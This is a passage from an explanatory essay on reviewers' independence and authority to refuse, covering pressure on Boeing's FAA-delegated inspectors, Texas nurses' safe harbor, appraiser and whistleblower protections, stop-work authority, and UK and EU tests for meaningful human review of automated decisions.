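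Unit members can work on certifying a design or on issuing the airworthiness certificate that each finished aircraft needs. The FAA certifies a design only once, so a missed flaw goes into every aircraft of that type. Neither process can go forward until someone signs, so everyone waiting for the aircraft knows who is delaying it.

### Reasons, deadlines and appraisals

Undue pressure means coercing a reviewer's judgment or interfering with it. Giving her reasons or evidence is not undue pressure, even if it changes her mind. Suppose a unit member finds that a bracket on a new 737 doesn't match the approved drawing and declines to sign. One way to judge her manager's response is to ask whether it has any bearing on the bracket.

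The checkpoint still works if Ruth's manager asks why she refused to sign. She may have used an outdated drawing, and a mistaken refusal holds up a good aircraft. If he shows her the current drawing and she signs, the checkpoint has worked. His questions become pressure if he keeps asking after she has answered, or if he questions every refusal and never an approval.

He might instead mention that the airline is collecting the aircraft on Friday. If he says so before the inspection, it would help Ruth decide which aircraft to look at first. Once she has found the fault, the date has no bearing on whether the bracket complies, so mentioning it can only affect her willingness to sign. A single remark is weak pressure, and she probably knew the date already. The pressure becomes undue if he keeps repeating the remark or hints at consequences for her if the delivery is late.

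In the third case, the manager never mentions the aircraft, but he writes Ruth's annual appraisal and his own results depend on deliveries. Even if he is scrupulously fair, Ruth may wonder whether a late aircraft will count against her. She has nothing to report, because nobody has done anything wrong. Her independence depends partly on reporting lines, so the company has to give the appraisal to someone who doesn't answer for deliveries. Training managers to behave well won't solve this problem.

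### Boeing's survey of its unit members

Boeing surveyed its unit members in November 2016, while it was seeking approval for the 737 MAX. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House Transportation Committee, which was investigating two fatal crashes of the aircraft. The committee reported that 39% of respondents "believed they had experienced undue pressure". Insurance Journal reports that 523 people responded and describes what they perceived as "potential undue pressure", such as bullying or coercion.

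That is about 204 people. Four-fifths of them, roughly 163, had encountered more than one such situation. In their comments, unit members mentioned high workloads, the schedule and the confusion of their dual role as the FAA's representatives and Boeing's technical experts.

Some of these incidents of "potential" undue pressure may have been ordinary arguments about evidence. The survey measured what people perceived, so it can't show how many of them approved something they would otherwise have refused. People with a complaint may also have been more likely to respond. Even if half of the 204 were mistaken, about 100 people at one company would still have experienced pressure while acting for the regulator.

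Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of the airliner division, said that Boeing regularly trained managers in how to treat unit members, and that the FAA had audited the company's follow-up and agreed with it. These are reasonable precautions, but two in five of those surveyed still believed they had experienced undue pressure, which looks worse given that nearly all of them knew how to report it.

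### Pressure and the 737 MAX's design flaw

A 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. Another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in March 2019, killing 157. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the committee's five main factors: production pressure, faulty design and performance assumptions, a culture of concealment, conflicted representation and Boeing's influence over FAA oversight. The evidence doesn't establish that managers bullied an engineer into approving a dangerous design.

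The design flaw was in MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In both crashes, faulty data from a single sensor made MCAS force the aircraft into repeated dives, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane*. Boeing had expected pilots to react in about four seconds. Its internal documents from 2015 onward recorded that a reaction slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic, and one of its test pilots had taken longer than that in a simulator. Boeing could find no record of sharing these documents with the FAA.

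One unit member asked about repeated activations of MCAS. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed the possibility and judged it no worse than a single activation. On this account, the unit member got an answer based on mistaken technical judgment.

Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told committee staff that he had approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a slow pilot reaction could be catastrophic. He lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and protecting him from pressure wouldn't have supplied it. He also had a reason to care about the schedule, since Boeing gave him a bonus in shares after the first flight, partly for keeping the program on time.

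The committee had good evidence of production pressure in the factory, which it treated as separate from pressure on unit members. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 plant in Renton, Washington, warned Boeing's leaders in the summer of 2018 about exhausted workers and slipping quality. He recommended temporarily halting production, but Boeing kept increasing it. Muilenburg told the committee that Boeing had added quality checkpoints in response to Pierson's concerns, and that competitive pressure "never, never takes priority over safety". The committee disagreed with him about Boeing's priorities, but it found no evidence that the production problems Pierson had identified contributed to either crash.

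Delegation may still have contributed to the crashes. In a July 2020 letter, members of Congress wrote that problems with the ODA had "played key contributing roles" (reported in Claims Journal, 2020). This is plausible, because a regulator that relies on a company's employees to judge a design also depends on the company to pass on what those employees know. But the 2016 survey doesn't show that anyone cleared MCAS because of pressure. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the final report, and their verdict on Boeing's motives is more open to dispute than the documents and testimony they collected.

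### The South Carolina cases

The clearest early allegations of undue pressure concern the 787, which Boeing builds in South Carolina. In August 2020 the FAA (2020) proposed two fines totaling $1.25 million. The larger, $1,066,655, was mainly about reporting lines. The FAA alleged that employees in two ODA units reported to managers who didn't hold approved ODA management positions from November 2017 to July 2019, and that managers outside the ODA interfered with unit members between September 2018 and May 2019. The smaller fine, $184,522, concerned an inspection of one 787-9 in February 2020.

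According to Insurance Journal, the FAA alleged that managers had pressed unit members to inspect an aircraft that wasn't eligible for inspection, harassed them to work faster and threatened to replace them. A unit manager who filed a report of undue pressure was "highly qualified" for a promotion but didn't get an interview. The FAA attributed the pressure to at least four managers. The executives it identified included the factory's vice president of 787 operations and the director of jet deliveries.

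Boeing called the proposed fines "a clear and strong reminder" of its obligations and said it would not tolerate undue pressure of any type. It also said it had investigated the allegations, disclosed them to the FAA and taken corrective action.

The FAA found that, despite the pressure, the unit members made sure the aircraft were fit to fly before they issued the certificates. Undue pressure does not always lead to false approvals, so an organization can have a serious problem with pressure while its inspection records look fine. But a unit member who gives in has less reason to report the pressure than one who resists, since a report would draw attention to her own signature. The cases that reach the regulator therefore probably make it look as if people resist more often than they do.

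The two halves of the larger fine also show why rules about reporting lines are useful: violations of them are easier to prove than harassment. The FAA needs witnesses to prove harassment and has to judge what a manager meant, but it can prove that unit members reported to the wrong managers just by comparing the organization chart with the approved one.

### The 2020 reform law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. One of its provisions, US Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020), prohibits supervisors at companies that make large aircraft from interfering with a unit member's authorized work. Supervisors who do so can personally face a civil penalty.

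The law defines interference in two ways. The first is "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would conclude were intended to improperly influence a unit member. The second is duties outside the ODA that conflict with a unit member's work for the FAA. This resembles the "dual role" that Boeing's unit members complained about in 2016.

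This definition covers only part of what Ruth's manager might do. The manager is clearly allowed to ask for her reasons and clearly banned from threatening to replace her if the aircraft is late. A polite daily reminder of the delivery date is less clear, because a manager could argue that it was neither blatant nor egregious. An ordinary appraisal by a manager with delivery targets doesn't fit either part of the definition well, because it involves no threat and gives Ruth no conflicting duties.

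A high threshold makes sense because the penalty falls on an individual, and managers who feared a fine for every argument might stop pointing out Ruth's mistakes. But with a high threshold, the ban can't secure unit members' independence without rules on who manages and pays them.

Ruth must promptly report any interference to an office that Boeing designates. That office investigates, then sends the FAA her report, its findings and an account of any action it took. This lets Boeing act quickly, but it also means Boeing investigates itself before the FAA sees the case.

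The reform also gives the FAA the power to approve unit members, under a neighbouring section of the US Code, 44741. The agency can therefore keep out people who lack the expertise or independence for the work. It has less influence over them once they join, because Boeing still sets their salaries.

Other parts of the Act keep some decisions away from unit members. The FAA may not delegate certain work on safety-critical design features until it has verified the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour. Boeing's four-second estimate of pilots' reaction time was one such assumption.

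### Salary rankings and unresolved complaints

The Act also created the expert panel, which reported in February 2024 after more than 250 interviews. It found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation by reorganizing the management of its ODA unit, which now reported to the company's chief aerospace safety office. However, Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and through furlough rankings, which affect who loses work in a downturn. The panel concluded that this possibility affected unit members' ability to do their delegated work effectively.

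The panel also learned that managers who decided on employees' pay, promotion and discipline could be assigned to investigate safety reports from within their own reporting chain, which made some employees hesitate to report concerns. Many employees distrusted the anonymity of Boeing's reporting system, Speak Up, and preferred to tell their manager, but this helps little when the manager is the source of the pressure. Executives also had a weak financial incentive to prioritize safety, since product safety accounted for only about 4% of their annual bonus award for 2022.

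The panel relied largely on interviews, so its account is better evidence of how retaliation could happen than of how often it did. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing, according to FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). In September 2024 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) cited new documents as evidence that Boeing's staff still felt pressure to put production speed ahead of quality.

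A month later, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) examined what happened to complaints. Boeing had passed 34 allegations of undue pressure to the FAA. Fifteen had gone unresolved for more than a year, and two of those for more than two years, KGW reported. They stayed unresolved partly because the FAA hadn't enforced its requirement for Boeing to supply enough information about each allegation, according to *US says FAA oversight of Boeing production 'not effective'*.

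Thirty-four allegations is few compared with the 204 people in the 2016 survey. Pressure may have fallen after the reorganization, or unit members may have stopped expecting reports to achieve anything. The delays make the second explanation plausible. An engineer who waits two years for an answer has to keep working, possibly with the manager she reported, and her colleagues can see the delay.

### A 737 MAX that didn't comply

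On September 12, 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed fining Boeing $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. One of them closely resembles Ruth's second case. A unit member had determined that a 737 MAX didn't comply with the applicable standards. A Boeing employee from outside the ODA pressured the unit member to sign it off so the company could meet its delivery schedule.

This incident is better evidence than the survey, because the unit member had already reached a conclusion and the FAA found a specific attempt to change it. The delivery date had no bearing on whether the aircraft complied. The FAA's announcement doesn't state whether the unit member signed, and it identifies the other person only as an employee. If that person wasn't a supervisor, the 2020 law's personal penalty wouldn't apply, but the FAA could still act against the company.

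The fine also covered hundreds of quality-system violations, two unairworthy aircraft that Boeing had presented for certificates, and actions connected with the January 2024 accident in which a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing said it was reviewing the proposed penalties and continuing to work on its safety culture, quality and accountability, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes to Fine Boeing $3.1M Over Widespread Safety Violations*.

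Boeing paid the full amount in January 2026, but the payment became public only in September. BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026) reports that both sides confirmed it. Senator Richard Blumenthal had called the fine inadequate and such penalties an easily absorbed "cost of doing business". He is probably right that the fine is a weak deterrent, but the FAA said it had imposed the maximum the law allows, so a larger fine would require a change in the law. A personal penalty might worry a manager more than a corporate fine of this size.

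### Boeing's inspectors sign again

While the fine was pending, the FAA began returning Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates. It had withdrawn that authority for the 737 MAX after the two crashes, and for the 787 because of production quality problems.

| Period | Who issued 737 MAX certificates | Who issued 787 certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2019 withdrawal | Boeing | Boeing |
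| 2019 to 2022 | FAA | Boeing |
| 2022 to September 2025 | FAA | FAA |
| September 29, 2025, to July 2026 | Boeing and FAA in alternating weeks, for some aircraft | Boeing and FAA in alternating weeks, for some aircraft |
| Since July 20, 2026 | Boeing | Boeing |

The ODA itself continued throughout. In 2022 the FAA renewed it for three years instead of the usual five, to check for progress on interference and independence, among other things. In April 2025 Senator Maria Cantwell (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, reminded the agency of this and asked whether Boeing had met the conditions. She also pointed out that FAA officials had first asked to return the certificates in August 2023, when inspectors were finding more problems per inspection. The Alaska Airlines accident happened before senior officials had approved the request. In May 2025 the FAA renewed the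 ODA for another three years, and in September the FAA (2025) announced the alternating weeks.

After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) concluded that production quality findings were comparable in the weeks when Boeing did the checks and the weeks when the FAA did. This was a sensible test because both checked aircraft from the same factories over the same period. But Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA was comparing results, so managers had an unusually strong reason not to pressure them. Similar findings could also mean both sides missed the same faults. The Inspector General had recommended specific, measurable criteria for returning the authority, but the FAA's July announcement gave no numerical threshold.

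The test also came before the full increase in workload. The FAA capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month after the Alaska Airlines accident and had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). At full output, the unit will have 24% more aircraft to certify each month. If Boeing doesn't add unit members, each will have about a fifth less time per aircraft.

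### The case for delegation

The FAA argues that its inspectors can do more good elsewhere than by issuing airworthiness certificates. Certification is the last stage of production, and inspectors who don't have to do it can watch critical assembly work, look for trends in defects and check that employees can report problems without fear. The Alaska Airlines accident supports this argument. The FAA was issuing every 737 MAX certificate itself when that aircraft left the factory, but it didn't catch that four key bolts had been left out earlier in production.

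Ending delegation would also be difficult. The FAA would have to replace the work of more than 1,000 people, and the expert panel found that the aviation industry had trouble recruiting. Many of the people qualified to judge Boeing's aircraft already work for Boeing. The panel warned that experience was declining even at Boeing, where the most expert unit members were taking on more delegated work and had less time to train others.

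These are strong reasons to use the company's engineers, but they don't justify letting managers with delivery targets influence those engineers' salaries or furlough rankings. Boeing could take those decisions away from such managers without losing expertise or adding inspections. The expert panel similarly recommended an investigation process independent enough that employees would trust they wouldn't suffer for speaking up.

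The FAA can also delegate some decisions and keep others. The FAA (2026) reports that when it certified the 737 MAX-7 in August 2026, after almost a decade of review, it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, system safety and human factors. These are the areas where Boeing's assumptions about MCAS had failed. This division makes sense because a wrong design approval affects every aircraft built to that design, whereas a wrong airworthiness certificate affects only one.

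## Authority to refuse and protection from retaliation

At Boeing, an aircraft can't get its certificate until someone in Ruth's unit signs. Other employers tell reviewers they have "authority" but mean much less. A reviewer with a veto can stop an item for good, while one with the power to pause can hold it until someone else has checked her concern. A reviewer who can only escalate passes the question to a more senior person, who decides. If a reviewer can only record dissent, the item goes ahead with her objection on file.

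The United Steelworkers union's guide *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022) describes several rules for dangerous industrial work that show how these powers differ. At Chevron Phillips Chemical, stopped work can't restart until the affected workers agree, which gives them something close to a veto. Federal rules let a construction crane operator pause a lift by refusing the load until a qualified person has decided that lifting it is safe. In California's oil refineries, the operator in charge of a unit can shut it down without asking management, but other employees can only escalate by recommending a shutdown to that operator.

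| Power | Who can overrule the reviewer | How fast | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Nobody who wants the item approved, though an independent body may hear an appeal | Slowly, if at all | The appeal decision |
| Pause | The person assigned to check her concern | Minutes or hours | A signed release, if the rules require one |
| Escalate | The senior person who receives the question | Whenever that person answers | A reply, if it has to be in writing |
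| Record dissent | Anyone who can approve the item | At once | Her objection, often with no answer to it |

Marta's "hold" button at the hospital paused the release of a drug, but it failed because the ward manager, who needed the bed, could override it. A pause is of little use if the person who can end it gains from the approval. If that person has to give a signed reason, the organization can at least find out later how often it overruled its reviewers and who was right. Clayton's loan reviewers had even less power, since they could only record dissent.

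### What a refusal costs the reviewer

In a simple model, a reviewer refuses an item when

chance of a defect × loss she cares about > personal cost of refusing

The loss she cares about is usually much smaller than the harm itself, most of which falls on other people. Suppose that letting a dangerous dose through would be as bad for Marta as losing $5,000, counting her distress and the risk to her licence. One refusal might cost her this much:

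| Cost | Example | Value to Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Half an hour on the phone after her shift | $25 |
| Score | A lower ranking, and so worse shifts | $25 |
| Pay | A 2.5% lower chance of a $2,000 bonus | $50 |
| Standing | An annoyed ward | $100 |
| Job | A 2% chance of losing a job worth $40,000 to her | $800 |
| Total | | $1,000 |

She will refuse only if she thinks the chance of a dangerous dose is above 20% ($1,000 ÷ $5,000). If her job were safe, a refusal would cost her $200 and she would refuse at anything above 4%.

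Now suppose 84 prescriptions look doubtful to her in a month. Sixty have a 5% chance of being dangerous, 20 have a 10% chance and four have a 50% chance, so she can expect seven dangerous ones. If her job is safe, she refuses all 84 and stops all seven. A one-in-fifty risk of dismissal leads her to refuse only the four most doubtful, which stops two of the seven on average, even though she has the same authority to refuse in both cases.

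The hospital also has to uphold her refusals. If the ward manager overrules half of them, each one prevents half as much harm on average, and her threshold for refusing rises from 20% to 40%. These numbers are invented and few people would do the calculation, but the model shows why a hospital can't fix the problem just by giving her a better button.

### Safe harbor for nurses in Texas

A nurse in Texas can invoke "safe harbor" when her employer asks her to do something she believes would violate her duty to a patient, such as caring for more patients than she safely can. The Texas Occupations Code's *Request for Peer Review Committee Determination* (2025) requires her to have a reasonable factual or legal basis. She fills in a short form at the time or, if patients need her immediately, tells her supervisor, who must write the request down. She then completes a detailed account before she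 leaves work.

A committee of the employer's nurses then decides whether the assignment violated her duty. The Texas Board of Nursing's *BON Safe Harbor Resources for Facilities* (2020) gives the committee 14 days from her request and bars anyone who makes personnel decisions about her from sitting on it. The chief nurse has another 48 hours to tell her the result, and must record the reason for any disagreement with it. Employers with fewer than eight nurses don't have to offer this review, according to Physicians Practice (2026).

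The nurse may accept the assignment while she waits for the committee's answer, which may not come until long after the shift ends. The Board can't discipline her for accepting, so her licence is protected, but her patients still have an overloaded nurse. In the model, this protection reduces the loss she cares about rather than the penalty for refusing, so it could make her less likely to refuse.

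A nurse who refuses the assignment has weaker protection. Her employer must consider the committee's finding before disciplining her for the refusal, but the finding isn't binding if the chief nurse believes in good faith that it is wrong. The Texas Occupations Code's *Protection for Refusal to Engage in Certain Conduct* also lets her refuse outright to do anything that would break the nursing rules, if she gives that reason at the time. But if a committee later finds that it wouldn't have broken them, the employer hasn't violated that section by punishing her, even if her mistake was honest. The employer still can't punish her for requesting the review.

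A nurse who sues has to prove retaliation, but the code's section on *Retaliatory Action* presumes it if she was punished within 60 days of a valid request or refusal. The employer then has to show another reason for the punishment. If she wins, she receives at least $5,000 in damages. If the employer suspended or fired her, she also gets her lost wages and either her job back or three months' pay.

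It is hard to tell how often Texas nurses use safe harbor because the Texas Board of Nursing tells them to give the forms to their employer, not the Board. Serena Bumpus of the Texas Nurses Association wrote that safe harbor had "taken on a negative tone over the years" (Bumpus (2020), in *Practice Tip of the Week*).

New Mexico passed its own law after a task force studied the Texas one. In *The Safe Harbor For Nurses Survey, One Year Later*, 52% of 463 nurses knew about the law. While 21% said they or a colleague had been in a situation that called for safe harbor, only 8% said they or a colleague had invoked it. Of those who answered a question about the aftermath, 80% said no follow-up review had taken place. Just 6% reported retaliation, but 63% didn't know whether there had been any. One nurse wrote that a supervisor had "laughed at us" when staff tried to invoke it. The percentages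 are rough, because any nurse in the state could answer and several could report the same event, but they suggest that underuse is common.

### Property appraisers

Before a bank lends against a house, an appraiser estimates the house's value. A low estimate can end the sale, and the appraiser depends on lenders for future work. The Federal Reserve's rules on appraisers' independence, introduced after the financial crisis, took effect in October 2009, and Congress largely wrote them into law in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *The Federal Reserve Board's Interim Final Rule on Valuation Independence*.

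The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) forbids anyone involved in the loan to use coercion, bribery or intimidation to make the value depend on anything except the appraiser's independent judgment. An attempt breaks the rule even if the appraiser doesn't give in, complain or lose work. Indirect attempts count too, such as a lender pressing an appraiser through the company that hired her (CFPB). The Texas Bankers Association's *Appraiser Independence Safeguards* lists common forms of pressure, including withholding payment, threatening to withhold future business and making the fee depend on the value. The lender can still argue with the appraiser, and sending her a comparable sale she overlooked isn't coercion.

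*Undue influence on property value*, from firsttuesday Journal, explains that a lender who learns of a violation can't lend on that appraisal without first confirming that it doesn't misrepresent the property's value. This is useful because it takes away what the pressure was meant to achieve, whereas a law against retaliation can only compensate the reviewer afterwards.

Unlike the Texas presumption, the ban on coercing appraisers doesn't shift the burden of proof, so whoever alleges coercion has to prove it. A threatening email makes this easy, but it is hard when a lender gives the next job to someone else without explanation. No figures seem to have been published on how often appraisers rely on the ban or succeed when they do.

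### Whistleblower law in aviation

The federal law AIR21 bans retaliation by airlines, aircraft manufacturers and many of their contractors, and would cover Ruth. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, explains how it handles complaints under the law in its *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform* (2026). The law protects an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a safety violation, even if she is mistaken. It also protects her if she refuses work that she reasonably believes would break the safety rules. In one case, a pilot refused to fly an aircraft until the airline had inspected it, because he thought it had been through severe turbulence.

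The employee has 90 days after the punishment to complain to OSHA. If her complaint describes a plausible link between her report and the punishment, OSHA asks the employer for its account and investigates. The law gives OSHA 60 days to do this (OSHA, 2003).

The burden of proof favours the employee. She needs to show only that her report was a contributing factor, meaning that it affected the employer's decision to act against her in any way, alone or with other factors. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same anyway. If it can't, OSHA can order the employer to reinstate her and pay her lost wages and legal fees. Either side can object and get a new hearing before a judge, but an objection doesn't automatically suspend the reinstatement.

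Even so, few complainants win. OSHA made 484 determinations under AIR21 in fiscal years 2018 to 2023:

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the employee | 13 | 3% |
| Settled | 81 | 17% |
| Dismissed | 330 | 68% |
| Withdrawn | 60 | 12% |

Many of the dismissed complaints may have been weak, and some employees may have won later before a judge. But a reviewer deciding whether to refuse has to rely on odds like these. If Marta had the same protection and a 19% chance of recovering everything she lost, the risk to her job would cost her about $650 instead of $800, and her threshold would fall only from 20% to 17%. The law does more if it also deters employers from retaliating, but we can't tell from complaint counts whether it does.

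OSHA's investigators also have less time per case. Its whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, while new complaints under all the laws it enforces rose from 3,243 to 3,352, or from about 22 per employee to 29. The administration has proposed moving AIR21 and similar cases to a new office with 38 of those employees, according to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*.

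### Stop-work authority in hazardous industries

Many oil, chemical and construction companies tell every worker to halt any job that looks unsafe. No general US law requires this, and the United Steelworkers found few studies of how it works in the United States. The union says workers may hold back because they fear dismissal, worry about the cost of a shutdown, lack support from co-workers or expect nothing to change after managers ignored earlier reports. Marta's table lists most of these as costs, and the last is the doubt that a refusal will hold. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* also cites a survey in which many employees feared retaliation for stopping work.

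A stop-work policy can make workers worse off. Some companies have workers sign a pledge to stop unsafe jobs, which lets managers blame them for continuing if there is an accident. The union wants contracts to forbid this.

The best evidence on how workers decide to stop work comes from *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021). As part of a three-month study of a water utility, a researcher rode with six repair crews. The crews frequently stopped jobs, usually by handing them to another crew, and treated this as routine. Stopping was easy when they could see it as finding the best way to get the job done, and they didn't regard it as a safety decision. Safety procedures made them consider stopping but rarely led them to do so, because the next crew would have met the same obstacle.

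Havinga and colleagues conclude that employers should give crews other ways to finish a job, which the crews can arrange themselves. They doubt that assertiveness training and formal policies are the best support. Assertiveness training has made people more willing to challenge superiors in exercises, but the wider aviation programs that included it haven't been shown to improve safety. The study covered only one utility and ten operators, and the crews' jobs were mostly routine repairs. Still, the finding fits the model, since the crews lost almost nothing by handing over a job.

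A checkpoint could offer something similar by letting Marta pass a doubtful prescription to a specialist without it counting against her. Her concern would have to be recorded with the prescription, or a busier colleague might sign it without questioning it.

### Delay and abuse

Employers can object that a reviewer who loses nothing by refusing will refuse too often. She may be overcautious, want to avoid a difficult item or hope to get back at a manager. Even an honest reviewer causes delays. When Marta's job is safe, 77 of her 84 refusals are false, and each one holds up a patient's medicine.

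Written reasons discourage careless refusals, but they also make refusing more burdensome. Texas sensibly asks nurses for a few lines at first and the full account later in the shift. Anyone who overrules a refusal should also have to give written reasons, as the state's chief nurses do. Texas also withdraws protection from Board discipline if a nurse invokes safe harbor in bad faith.

A fast second review limits the delay. If a senior pharmacist from outside the ward answers each of Marta's 84 holds within 15 minutes, patients wait at most 21 hours in total, compared with 84 days if each answer takes a day. At a refinery in Delaware City, the supervisor and a union steward at the scene first try to resolve a stoppage, and they bring in the department manager and the union president only if they can't settle it. The refinery's 2021 agreement with the union requires a record of every stoppage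 and guarantees that nobody loses pay, even if the hazard turns out not to exist.

An employer should also track false refusals, but a high rate is not by itself a sign of abuse. If Marta is right to hold every prescription with a 5% chance of being dangerous, 95% of those holds will turn out to be unnecessary. The employer can learn more by comparing her with colleagues who review similar prescriptions and checking whether her written reasons fit the charts.

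## Authority and competence as a legal test of human involvement

Whistleblower and safe-harbor laws protect a reviewer who refuses. Under European and UK data protection law, her employer may also have to show that she made a decision. Suppose the benefits office's program drafts a denial and a reviewer signs it. A person made the decision if she weighed the claim first, but if she signed without looking, the law treats the denial as solely automated, which gives the office duties it may not have planned for.

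### Why the law needs a test

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. An organization may fully automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. If the organization relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

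If any human involvement were enough to exempt a decision from Article 22, an employer could avoid these limits by paying someone to click "approve". The concern dates back to at least 1978, when France barred its courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour.

The UK has loosened its version of the rule. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply only to decisions made on or after February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organization can now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about the decision, lets them respond to and contest it, and provides human intervention. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health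 or ethnicity.

A sham review can therefore make the decision itself unlawful in the EU. In the UK the decision may be lawful, but the organization must offer the safeguards, and it probably hasn't set them up if it believed its staff were deciding.

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for UK local government, describes two points at which human review matters. Review before a decision takes effect can keep it from counting as solely automated, and review afterwards can be one of the safeguards. The two need very different numbers of staff, because an office must review every decision that it doesn't want to count as solely automated, while the safeguard applies only to people who ask for it.

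### From the European guidelines to Article 22A

The phrase "authority and competence" comes from guidelines on Article 22 that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in October 2017. Under these guidelines, the person who oversees a decision must have the authority and competence to change it and must consider all the relevant data. Binns and Gallo repeated the phrase in *Automated Decision Making*, an April 2019 post for the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). They added that reviewers must weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation and consider other factors.

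The test requires both authority and competence. A new recruit may have the authority to reverse a program's score without understanding how the program works, and an expert who spots a mistake in the score may need her manager's permission to correct it.

The phrase "authority and competence" doesn't appear in Article 22A, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The article doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, a law firm's guide, advises organizations to watch for secondary legislation that defines the term. For now, they have to rely mainly on the ICO's interpretation, which still considers authority and competence. In its report on recruitment, the ICO says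 the critical question is whether a person can influence the decision before it applies and has the "authority, discretion and competence" to alter it.

### The UK regulator's draft criteria

On March 31, 2026, the ICO published draft guidance on the new articles. The chapter on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives five criteria for meaningful involvement and describes them as non-exhaustive.

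The reviewer must assess the decision, and be able to change it, before the organization applies it. If a benefits office's software stops a payment on Monday and a reviewer reads the file on Thursday, she may correct a mistake, but the software made the original decision. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because the designers finish long before anyone makes a claim. Entering data for the system to process doesn't count either.

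The reviewer must be able to affect the outcome. Her right to edit the software's recommendation is useless if the software restores the original overnight.

**Discretion and authority to alter the decision.** A reviewer who sends comments to her manager may influence the result without having any authority over it. A reviewer who can only record dissent would fail this criterion. If a reviewer escalates a case, the involvement that counts is presumably that of the senior person who decides it. That person would have to review the evidence and not just the reviewer's note.

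The reviewer must have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The law firm Slaughter and May sees more emphasis here on the reviewer's own capacity than in earlier guidance. The regulator's older AI guidance, *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, is more specific about what reviewers should learn, including how often the system could be wrong and when it may mislead them.

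**Attention to the relevant data.** The reviewer must take into account the data and factors behind the decision. Under the older, stricter guidance, a reviewer who sees only what the system saw arguably isn't considering any additional factors, so her review may not be meaningful. That guidance suggests that reviewers might gather more information by speaking to the person concerned.

The ICO gives an example of a decision that passes the test of human involvement. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late several times, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The decision passes because the manager chose how to respond to the flag.

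The reviewer has to apply the criteria to each decision about a person, so spot checks aren't enough. If the benefits office produces 2,400 drafts a day and reviews a random 10%, 240 claimants may get a human decision, but the other 2,160 get an automated one, even though their files could have been picked. The ICO's audit toolkit treats sampling as part of testing a system, but Article 22A applies to the decision about each claimant.

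The draft also tells organizations to record how the human was involved. A signature alone would be a poor record because it looks the same whether or not the reviewer read the file.

The ICO hasn't finalized the guidance. Its consultation closed on May 29, 2026 (ICO, 2026), and the ICO's *Technology*, a list of guidance in development, gave the publication date as "Winter 2026". On November 13, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice. According to Rijo's *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (2026), the ICO also asked for evidence on AI agents by November 20, including how logs can support lawful multi-stage decisions.

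### When a glance at a red score isn't a decision

The ICO has applied the test to hiring. In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its report on recruitment, it found that most employers thought their automated tools only supported decisions. These tools typically give each candidate a suitability score, and managers choose whom to take forward. The employers couldn't consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. Managers were often unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

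In the ICO's case study, a manager can see each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. She was trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager has full access to the answers and rejects the candidates herself.

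The same manager can therefore make both human and automated decisions in one afternoon. She considers the candidates who succeed, but only the software assesses those who fail, even though they have more reason to want a second look.

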